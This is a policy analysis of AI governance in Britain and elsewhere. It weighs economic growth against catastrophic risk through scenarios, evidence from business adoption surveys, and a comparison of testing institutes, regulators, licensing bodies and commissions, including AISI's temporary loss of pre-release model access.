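The power to halt models matters a great deal in the first and fourth scenarios and little in the other three. Compulsory incident reporting would help in more of them. Officials could use it to trace accidents in the first, follow criminal use in the third and notice early trouble in the fourth, and it would be little burden in the fifth. It would do nothing for workers who lose their jobs in the second, who would need retraining or income support. A government that wanted to be ready for all five would therefore probably start with reporting and help for workers, and give a regulator the power to halt models as insurance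 against the first and fourth.

The Government Office for Science chose the scenarios because they were plausible and different from one another, so "high in two out of five" does not mean a 40% probability. Counting the scenarios treats them as equally likely, which brings in the kind of probability that the method was supposed to avoid.

The scenarios are also dated. In AI Disappoints, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than the chatbots of 2023. That was reasonable to imagine in 2023, but it is now hard to believe because AI agents already carry out long, complex tasks. Businesses could still struggle to make money from AI, which is the other half of the scenario.

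### The OECD's trajectories

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) presents four paths as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is not much better than today's. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across most kinds of mental work.

These trajectories help test when a policy would be needed. If progress stalls, the UK's testing institute can probably keep up with its present methods, and most of the economic gain comes from helping firms use existing models. If progress accelerates, a law that takes three years to pass may arrive too late, and a regulator without staff who understand the newest models would be of little use. A plan to raise an institute's budget slowly until 2030 therefore relies, perhaps unintentionally, on progress following one of the slower paths.

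These trajectories are less useful for deciding between growth and safety, because they differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. Faster progress raises both the possible gain and the possible danger, so ministers can cite the last trajectory as a reason to invest if they want growth or to regulate if they fear catastrophe. Separating the gain from the danger would require at least two versions of each trajectory, one where people find reliable ways to control advanced AI and one where they don't. The British set is older but better for this purpose, because it treats safety as a separate uncertainty.

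### How the choice of scenarios can settle the answer

Whoever picks the scenarios strongly influences the result. A power to halt models has costs and no benefits if no scenario includes a catastrophe, and it looks essential if every scenario includes an escaped AI, so neither set tests whether the power is worth having. The end date also matters, since a set that stops in 2030 leaves out any disaster that takes longer to develop.

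In his "asymmetric bet", for example, Clifford tested investment only against futures without a disaster, so no result could have counted against going faster. Advocates of a ban make the opposite mistake if they compare catastrophe only with a pause that merely delays the benefits. They should also test a future where a less careful country takes the lead.

One remedy is for someone other than the department proposing a policy to choose the scenarios. HM Treasury requires officials to test any proposal that lasts until 2040 or beyond against at least two climate scenarios, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. A department planning a sea wall can't leave out the hotter scenario, even if it makes the wall look too low. The Treasury could likewise require major AI proposals to work both if progress stalls and if it accelerates without reliable means of control. People would argue about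 which scenarios to include, but they would do so once and in public, before they knew whose policy would benefit.

The Treasury also recommends looking for flexibility, especially when a decision is hard to reverse. Officials can value the right to change course later, much as an investor values an option to buy shares. A regulator provides this kind of option if it already has legal powers and trained staff but uses them only when tests show a specific danger. Maintaining the regulator costs money even if the danger never appears. Publishing an open-weight model removes flexibility, because nobody can take the model back if later evidence shows it is dangerous. Calculating the exact value of flexibility would again require probabilities, which the Treasury warns can make an analysis look more accurate than it is.

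### Which reports did any weighing

None of the main British, Canadian, Australian or American reports multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by its cost and compares the result with the economic gain. Some compare the two qualitatively, and others discuss both without comparing them.

The House of Lords committee weighed opportunity against catastrophic risk most explicitly. It defined a catastrophe, judged its probability over a chosen period, and said which measures it considered disproportionate. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the committee did can see which of its conclusions would change. In the United States, Egan and colleagues compared deaths from nuclear power with deaths from coal. This measures the harm from a technology and the harm from excessive caution in the same unit, as Jones does with extinction and mortality, but they made no such comparison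 for AI.

The Gladstone plan, by Harris and colleagues, reported estimates of the chance of catastrophe but gave no figure for the growth that its proposed limits would sacrifice. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated the economic gain in detail but not the harm that regulation might prevent. Readers of either report therefore could not tell whether the benefits of the recommended policy outweighed its drawbacks.

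Canada's strategy and the American action plan come closer to simply listing both sides. They present large benefits, mention serious risks and fund some work on each, without explaining why the balance is right. *Guardrails for growth* mostly does the same, although the Commons committee complained that nobody had defined acceptable risk and asked ministers to do so. Ministers could not sensibly set such a limit without some idea of what it would cost.

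In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present software that scores how much policy proposals emphasise safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition and industrial policy. They deliberately don't judge whether a proposal is good, and they argue that every method of analysis involves value judgements. Like the earlier counts of topics in national strategies, these scores are a poor guide to priorities, because one short clause can let a regulator stop a model.

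## Whether safeguards slow the adoption of AI or speed it

By the Productivity Commission's formula, even a small change in adoption would matter far more to Australia than a regulator's budget.

If safeguards are a burden, firms covered by a new rule should adopt AI more slowly, or launch fewer AI products, than similar firms it doesn't cover. If growth depends on safeguards, distrust should be keeping many firms from using AI, and use should rise after independent checks of the products. Adoption that kept rising while trust fell would count against the second view, and a rule that made firms adopt AI faster would count against the first. Both views could also be right about different rules, with some slowing adoption and others speeding it.

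### Why firms say they don't use AI

The most detailed British evidence is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 firms with at least five staff between February and May 2025, when only 16% used AI. They asked each firm what had prevented it from adopting AI, then how significant each barrier was.

DSIT called ethical concerns the most significant barrier, because 80% of the firms that had them rated them as significant. But only 22% of firms had them. Multiplying the two percentages gives a better idea of how much each barrier matters across all firms:

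| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, rated it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Unclear rules and ethical worries each trouble about a fifth of firms, while more than twice as many can't see a use for AI. Most businesses also told DSIT that their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use. Skills are a common problem elsewhere too. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites an OECD report in which half of small and medium-sized firms named a skills shortage as their main barrier.

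Safeguards might matter more to firms that are close to adopting AI. Among the 219 firms in the DSIT survey that planned to use AI, 43% said regulation was unclear. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why they don't. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, reports that in 2025, 70% of these firms lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about breaching data protection and privacy. 18% thought AI would not be useful. These firms made up 11% of all firms in the survey's scope, so legal doubts held back about 6% of the total. Euronews (2026), using another analysis of the Eurostat data, puts that share at 7.5%.

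Firms' uncertainty about the law can support either side, because an unsure firm might want a clearer rule or no rule at all. A firm that worries about breaching data protection law may also fear the regulator more than the AI. The EU has a comprehensive AI law, yet the share of firms unsure about the legal consequences barely moved between 2024 and 2025, from 52.5% to 53.6%. Most of the law's duties had not yet begun, so this is only weak evidence that legislation fails to reassure firms. Large companies seem no more confident than small ones, even though they can afford lawyers. In Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025), which covers German firms in 2024, 58% of both the smallest and the largest firms gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI.

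Regulators could fix some of this uncertainty without a new law. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee found that financial firms had little clarity about how existing rules apply to AI in practice, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*. The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year.

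### What firms and the public distrust

Firms mostly worry about ordinary failures. In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, 65% of small businesses that use software named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, 51% named data security and privacy, and 33% named regulation and compliance. The ethical concerns in DSIT's follow-up interviews were often about job losses and the loss of human contact.

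Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses gave the Commons Business and Trade Committee a typical example in June 2026. A fashion business considered using AI to design T-shirts but held back because it didn't know whether it, the customer or the AI company would own the designs. Wilson said that 27% of small businesses were concerned about how to use AI securely, ethically and responsibly.

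The surveys give little sign that fear of an engineered pandemic stops firms from using chatbots, partly because neither DSIT nor Eurostat offered catastrophe as an answer. "Trust" is also a vague word. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reported that cost, skills and trust were holding back the 1,320 small British firms in one survey. The foreword to the survey report, *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, instead lists cost, skills and "a need to see proof that it works". A free trial might satisfy an owner who wants such proof.

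Public surveys give more support to the argument that safeguards speed adoption by building trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. But people who are uncomfortable with a technology may still use it. The KPMG and University of Melbourne study that ranked Canada low for trust found that 66% of people across 47 countries used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it.

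British businesses have behaved similarly. The share of firms with ten or more staff that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to official figures reported by the law firm CMS (2026). Britain had no general AI law during those years, and Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the committee that public attitudes to AI were "taking a bit of a nosedive". The rise in adoption is hard to reconcile with the claim that people won't use AI unless they trust it.

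The weaker claim that distrust keeps use shallow is more plausible. Only 10% of the firms using AI did so extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per firm rose from just 1.4 to 1.6. Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, told the Business and Trade Committee in July that adoption was often widespread but shallow, partly because people weren't sure how far they wanted to go. Wilson likewise said worried firms could be using AI more, or in other parts of the business.

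Wilson also reported that firms using AI were more likely than non-users to believe it gives inaccurate answers. If so, some distrust comes from experience, and a certificate would remove that distrust only if it helped firms find more accurate products.

### What broad rules have cost

The best evidence that rules can reduce growth comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has covered most organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to disappear, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture capital investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones, at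 least in the short run.

Some of the lost apps were presumably intrusive or abandoned, so losing them may have done little harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Janssen and colleagues also estimated that the law would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run. This is evidence against the argument from trust, according to which people should use apps more once the law protects their data.

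The cost of complying with the EU's AI Act depends heavily on a firm's size. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, such as software for choosing job applicants, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, that is 5% to 9% of the system's price. But a study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A company with a hundred products could spread that cost across them, while a start-up with only one might have to spend more than the product is worth.

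The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards were not ready and that member states were late in appointing enforcement authorities. Firms would have had to comply without knowing exactly how, which the Commission thought would raise their costs and slow innovation. The delay is good evidence that badly prepared rules are expensive, but weaker evidence that the requirements themselves were too strict.

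### Who pays for a rule

GDPR covers millions of organisations, whereas a regulator for frontier AI might deal with about ten. If compulsory tests cost a developer £20 million for each model, and the developer passed the whole cost on to 20 million paying customers, each would pay £1. By contrast, £1,000 of paperwork for each of Britain's roughly 1.4 million employers would cost £1.4 billion. The GDPR studies are therefore a reason to worry about rules for everyone who uses AI, but they provide little evidence of what testing a few models would cost.

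Some proposals would bind far more firms than others. According to ITPro, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone in the AI supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with lighter duties for low-risk systems. The Commons business committee's proposed regulator would mainly deal with developers. OpenAI also wants mandatory rules to focus on the biggest AI companies, but rich companies can absorb the cost of independent testing most easily, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*.

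The Federation of Small Businesses asked the government to regulate large AI models "upstream", before they reach its members. Wilson thought the small number of large developers would make this slightly easier. The Federation also wanted a voluntary "responsible AI essentials" programme, modelled on the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, to help firms set limits on their own use of AI and perhaps get insurance. Its support for upstream regulation is not surprising, because its members would benefit from rules that other companies pay for. But it does suggest that small firms don't regard all regulation as a threat, even though people who put growth first often say they are protecting such firms.

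Other witnesses were less interested in new safeguards. Ali mostly asked for tax relief and for more public contracts for start-ups. David Spence of the government agency Innovate UK thought Britain already balanced regulation well, though he wanted firms to know that somebody had checked the tools they were buying. Investors told the Business and Trade Committee in April that a lack of capital was the main constraint on British AI companies. Karim Palant, who represents private investors, said fear of regulatory trouble deterred ordinary businesses from buying AI. He also thought British developers' understanding of EU rules gave them an advantage when selling in the EU. A strict rule can therefore help companies that already know how to meet it, even if it slows the market as a whole.

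Ministers have generally sided with the argument that safeguards speed adoption by building trust. In evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said people too often treat adoption and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlap. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, told the business committee that trust was vital to the use of technology at work. McDougall favoured sandboxes, in which firms try new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. He hoped they would give investors certainty in areas such as self-piloting ships, where Britain has no regulatory framework. None of this evidence shows how much a particular safeguard would increase adoption.

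Even a rule that covers only a few developers can disrupt everyone else if it delays or suspends a model. In June 2026, the month the White House restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, Ali said recent events had shown that relying on one provider was a supply chain risk. McDougall thought small firms would not adopt AI if the decision felt irreversible. Making it easy to switch providers would reassure cautious buyers and let a regulator suspend a dangerous model with less disruption.

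### Selling AI assurance abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee based its hope of exporting AI assurance on evidence from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton. In April she told the Business and Trade Committee that the industry was "going to get very big" and that Britain could lead it, pointing to the AI Security Institute and a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. She argued that demand would grow because almost anyone can now build software with AI, and buyers need to know whether it is safe. She did not estimate the size of the market.

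In November 2024, the UK government reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country, including 84 specialists. Together, the 524 firms employed more than 12,000 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. The government thought this contribution could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. Even £6.5 billion is only about 0.2% of Britain's current GDP and less than 2% of the £400 billion that the committee hopes to gain from AI as a whole.

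The £6.5 billion also isn't a forecast of exports. When a British hospital pays a British auditor to test its software, the auditor's income is the hospital's compliance cost, so the country gains only if the test prevents harm or helps the hospital use AI more. Sales abroad bring in new money, but foreign customers will buy a British certificate only if their governments accept it or they value it for other reasons. AISI's expertise will help, but a reputation for testing frontier models won't automatically win foreign contracts to audit ordinary products such as payroll software.

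### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could test the argument from trust with a randomised trial. They would give several thousand small firms the same list of AI products. A third of the firms would also see independent test results, a third would also get free training, and the rest would get only the list. A year later, the researchers would compare how much the firms in each group spent on AI and how many used it in their main work. If 35% of firms would use AI anyway, about 1,500 firms in each group would give a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. If the test results raised use more than training did, ministers would have a reason to put assurance first. If the test results made no difference, the argument from trust would be much weaker, at least for everyday products.

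Testing whether compulsory rules slow adoption would need a different study. When the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, researchers could compare European firms just inside the law's scope with similar firms just outside it, before and after that date. They would have to allow for firm size, because the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) found that adoption in Britain depends more on size than on productivity. Otherwise they could easily draw the wrong conclusion. For example, 21% of firms in finance and property used AI in the DSIT survey, compared with 16% of all firms, but this does not prove that the heavy regulation of finance made its firms adopt AI.

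The business committee expects that a power to halt frontier models would help prevent an accident that turns customers against AI. Neither study would measure that benefit. Researchers could get some evidence by checking whether firms cut their AI spending after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to a much worse accident, since nobody died in the break-in and most small businesses had probably never heard of the company.

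## Whether to create an advisory institute or a regulator

National reports recommend several kinds of public body, and a body's name often doesn't show what its staff could do. The important differences are whether officials can examine a model before release, publish their findings, demand information, impose conditions, stop training or release, and punish a company that disobeys. The power to halt a frontier model is of little use to a body that can't examine the model first. The table shows which powers each kind of body usually has, though a particular law could change any of them.

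| Body | See a model before release | Publish findings | Demand information | Impose conditions | Stop training or release | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | If the developer agrees | Yes, apart from trade secrets | No | No | No | No |
| Separate regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law allows | Yes |
| Licensing body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the licence | Yes, by refusing a licence | Yes |
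| Office at the centre of government | Through other bodies | Yes | From departments | No | Only with another body's powers | No |
| Temporary commission | No | Yes | Only with subpoena powers | No | No | No |

Suppose that, a week before a launch, testers find that a new model gives novices real help in making a virus, while the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. Staff at a safety institute can argue with the developer, warn ministers and perhaps go public. A regulator can order a delay. A licensing body, like the agency Gladstone AI proposed, can refuse permission. An office at the centre of government can gather the relevant ministers by the evening, but it needs another body's legal powers to stop the launch. A temporary commission can recommend a law to cover future launches.

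Regulators and licensing bodies differ most when they are short of staff. Developers released about 18 frontier models during the eight months the Atlantic Council's commission worked, or roughly 27 a year. If officials could assess only 15 a year, a licensing body would delay the other 12, including safe ones, while an ordinary regulator would let them through unexamined. People who fear a catastrophe would probably prefer the licensing body, and people who put growth first would prefer the ordinary regulator.

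### AISI's first two years

Britain's AISI is the best example of how much a body can do without legal powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to the £100 million taskforce of 2023, which ministers modelled on the one for Covid-19 vaccines. Anthropic's Jack Clark said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but he found that AISI's staff began large-scale tests as soon as they had access to a model. Ministers could set AISI up in months partly because it needed no Act of Parliament, but without one, developers had no duty to let it test their models.

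On 28 May 2024, weeks before a general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but called its lack of access to future models a "major concern", according to Research Professional News. Computer Weekly noted an earlier Politico report that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. The developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to submit new models, so the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked the next government to name any developer that didn't.

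AISI had also said it would not call any system safe or take responsibility for a release, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That fairly described an advisory body's job, but it left every release decision with people who stood to profit from it. The committee wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had asked for changes.

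Publicity of this kind would take little effort, need no new law, and show how complete AISI's access is. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings led to changes before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make models safer. But Narayan did not say how many models AISI had requested but not received.

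Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 the new government told the committee that it would soon consult on legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government also promised to establish AISI by Act of Parliament, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The Act would have made it harder for ministers to close or redirect AISI, but a developer could still have refused to give it a model.

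Ministers could easily redirect the institute. A month later, on 14 February 2025, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal misuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The work on catastrophic risk survived. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists still wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. But the department's announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for growth, so the department was courting a company whose models it also tested.

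The government's promise of a law weakened during 2025. In March it was still "clear in its ambition" to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention legislation. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the exchange.

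AISI gained informal influence instead. In August 2025 its chief technology officer also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). An adviser who reports directly to the Prime Minister may achieve more than a regulator that is ignored. But this kind of influence depends on who is in office, and Britain had a new Prime Minister within a year of the appointment.

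### The lost access of September 2026

In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He also said ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*.

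Within weeks, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it.

A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked big advances for the whole industry. He said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s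 new AI models*.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained its access after 17 days. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House's request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He admitted that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

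The episode supports part of the case for legal powers, because voluntary access failed for a model whose relaxed safeguards made outside testing especially useful. But the obstacle seems to have been the American government rather than a developer trying to hide something. A British law would have left Anthropic facing conflicting demands from two governments. The lost access is therefore strong evidence that AISI can't rely on goodwill, but much weaker evidence that a British law would solve the problem.

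### Whether the testers should also enforce

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written jointly with several academics, makes the fullest case for keeping AISI out of enforcement. It compares AISI with the National Physical Laboratory and its American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which both have a reputation for technical expertise and are not regulators. It argues that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted and independent adviser if it became a regulator.

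A developer may show AISI an unfinished model and admit what worries its own engineers if it expects useful advice in return. If it expects a fine instead, it will probably consult its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. As a regulator, AISI could then have more power to demand information but know less about the models.

The Tony Blair Institute proposed an Act to make AISI an independent body that would develop tests, monitor whether companies kept their safety commitments, and publicly report the results. AISI would leave enforcement to others, mainly existing regulators, though ministers might get temporary powers to impose penalties. The institute thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary. Oversight of health data is already divided somewhat like this, with the National Data Guardian giving guidance and the Information Commissioner holding the legal powers.

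This division would protect trust less than it seems to. If a minister fines a company because AISI reported that it had broken its commitments, the company has good reason to be guarded with AISI. The regulator proposed in *Guardrails for growth* would face the same problem, because it would rely on AISI's technical work. Parliament could reduce the problem by protecting some of what developers tell AISI, so that a company could report a near miss without the report being used to punish it.

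Employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Large developers presumably prefer a tester that can't punish them. But as long as developers decide how much to reveal, a government has to consider that preference.

An independent AISI would also need clearer duties to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained in September that AISI had not confirmed a meeting with his committee almost two months after the request. Independence also has little effect unless it is written into law. The Tony Blair Institute points to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result.

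The Labour supporter who wrote in LabourList drew the opposite conclusion from AISI's expertise, arguing that AISI was well placed to become the regulator because it already had the technical staff. That is an advantage, since the Lords committee had found that several regulators had almost no AI specialists. By 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators build their AI skills. A separate regulator would have to hire from the same small pool as AISI or depend on AISI for most of its technical judgements.

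The Tony Blair Institute expected that a new regulatory function would also take several years to set up. If it took three, and the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, AI could complete tasks about 150 times as long by the time the regulator opened. That trend may well slow down, but the possibility that it won't makes a temporary arrangement important. Ministers could use powers of their own in the meantime, though the White House's unpredictable treatment of Fable shows the risk of leaving such decisions to politicians without published standards.

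A company that expects to fail a safety test has the most to gain by refusing it, so voluntary testing works best with developers that already care about safety. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. In 2024 it held back from recommending stronger powers mainly because it considered the security risks from frontier models at the time to be limited. AISI's later results on biology and cyber-attacks have weakened that premise, so the paper's reasoning now supports stronger powers than it did in 2024.

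### A regulator that enforces principles

In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI called for a regulator outright. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper. The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because the Institute's earlier paper left open when a regulator should be created.

Ritchie and colleagues would require frontier developers not to impose intolerable risks on society, to protect their models from theft, and to give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. Each company would decide how to comply, and the regulator would judge whether it had done enough. A more prescriptive law might require a particular test, which would be useless once models had learned to recognise it.

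The duties could apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to any model trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest so far. Under the second option, if the largest model had used 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the duties would begin at 5 × 10²⁶, and the threshold would rise with every new record. Unlike ControlAI's fixed threshold, a relative threshold would keep most small companies exempt as computing got cheaper. But older models would also become exempt while remaining just as dangerous. Ritchie and colleagues recognise that regulators would need other measures, such as a model's number of users or its dangerous abilities.

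They also answer the common objection that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Many industries have rules at several stages. For example, a drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. They argue that users, not developers, will probably get most of the economic value of AI. If so, well-designed rules for a handful of developers need not cost the country much, as long as the models remain available.

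A regulator would have to decide which risks are "intolerable", and officials who know less about a model than its makers will struggle to contradict them. A regulator that enforces principles therefore needs more expertise than one that checks whether a company has filled in a form. The Commons business committee's plan could help, because ministers would set the limits on risk. Broad duties would also help the committee's plan, by giving its regulator something to enforce while ministers were still arguing about the exact limits.

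### The American testing centre

The American equivalent of AISI has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, under President Biden's order on AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

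It kept much of its remit under its new name. From 2025 it had to promote American innovation, resist excessive regulation by foreign governments and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, but it still had voluntary agreements with developers and still tested for cyber, biological and chemical threats.

CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). This is a small budget for the country where most leading Western developers are based. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $10 million, so saving one American life a year would justify CAISSI's whole budget.

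Even so, CAISI's results may affect a release more than those of the larger AISI, because they reach people who can stop a launch. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's system for testing frontier models before deployment. In June 2026 the White House held back both Fable and GPT-5.6, which no British minister had the legal power to do.

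The administration now plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because it has had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move would bring them closer to the decisions, but also to a President who wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scientists in that position may find it hard to report unwelcome results. If the centre had been an independent body with a legal duty to publish, they would have had some protection.

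### Offices at the centre and temporary commissions

Britain has coordinating bodies too. The government set up a Central AI Risk Function to help departments reduce the risks from AI, and in November 2026 Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee that he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the committee will cover both AI's opportunities and its safety.

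This Cabinet committee is a sensible place to weigh economic growth against catastrophic risk, because its members can settle disputes between departments. A minister who wants a new data centre can't ignore one who fears an attack. But the committee meets in private, as Cabinet committees do, and has no powers of its own over developers. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they can decline that help.

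In the United States, Trump's Super Intelligence Force is temporary. It works under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and has 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's Commerce Secretary, proposes that Congress create a temporary commission of its own. The commission would include members of Congress from both parties, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and public-interest representatives. It would have six months to produce a first report, so that the new Congress could act on it in spring 2027.

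Baird would have the commission answer four questions:

- what the federal government should do, and which abilities it needs to build
- what developers and the businesses that deploy AI are responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how developers, agencies and allies should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird thinks Congress is unprepared and that a commission would let people with different views learn from each other. She cites two precedents. After the Cold War, some members of Congress doubted that the country still needed the CIA, and a commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force on sharing intelligence. The task force produced a detailed plan in six months, and agencies began to carry it out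 before the official 9/11 Commission had finished.

These precedents give more reason to hope for speed than for agreement. The 9/11 Commission investigated an attack that had already happened, whereas an AI commission would have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. America has already had a good deal of advice on AI, from Eric Schmidt's commission in 2021 and the Atlantic Council's in June 2026. Another report would be most useful if legislators helped write it and felt obliged to turn its recommendations into law.

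Baird partly avoids the usual complaint that a commission is an excuse for delay by calling for some immediate steps, including independent reviewers inside companies and a government safety review. Acting early matters because AI's cyber abilities could double again while the commission is still taking evidence. She is less persuasive when she says the developers' own warnings should end the debate about whether government needs to act. Companies sometimes ask for rules that burden their competitors, so Congress would still have to examine their requests.

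### Whether budgets and powers match the dangers

AISI's budget of about £60 million a year, eight times CAISI's $10 million, is small compared with the dangers it studies. A year's spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the AI-assisted pandemic in the earlier illustration, which kills 690,000 people in Britain, by about 1 in 23,000. The government has promised another £500 million, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street gave no breakdown.

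AISI's shortage of powers is a bigger problem than its shortage of money, because more money would pay for more tests but wouldn't get it a model that a developer withholds. Which powers would help depends on the danger. For biological weapons, AISI already has the skills to find the danger, but Britain lacks the power to delay a release, which matters most for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it. For loss of control, officials would also need a right to know what was happening during training and internal use, before AISI would normally test a model. For ordinary cyber-attacks, repairing vulnerable systems would probably do more good than any power over developers.

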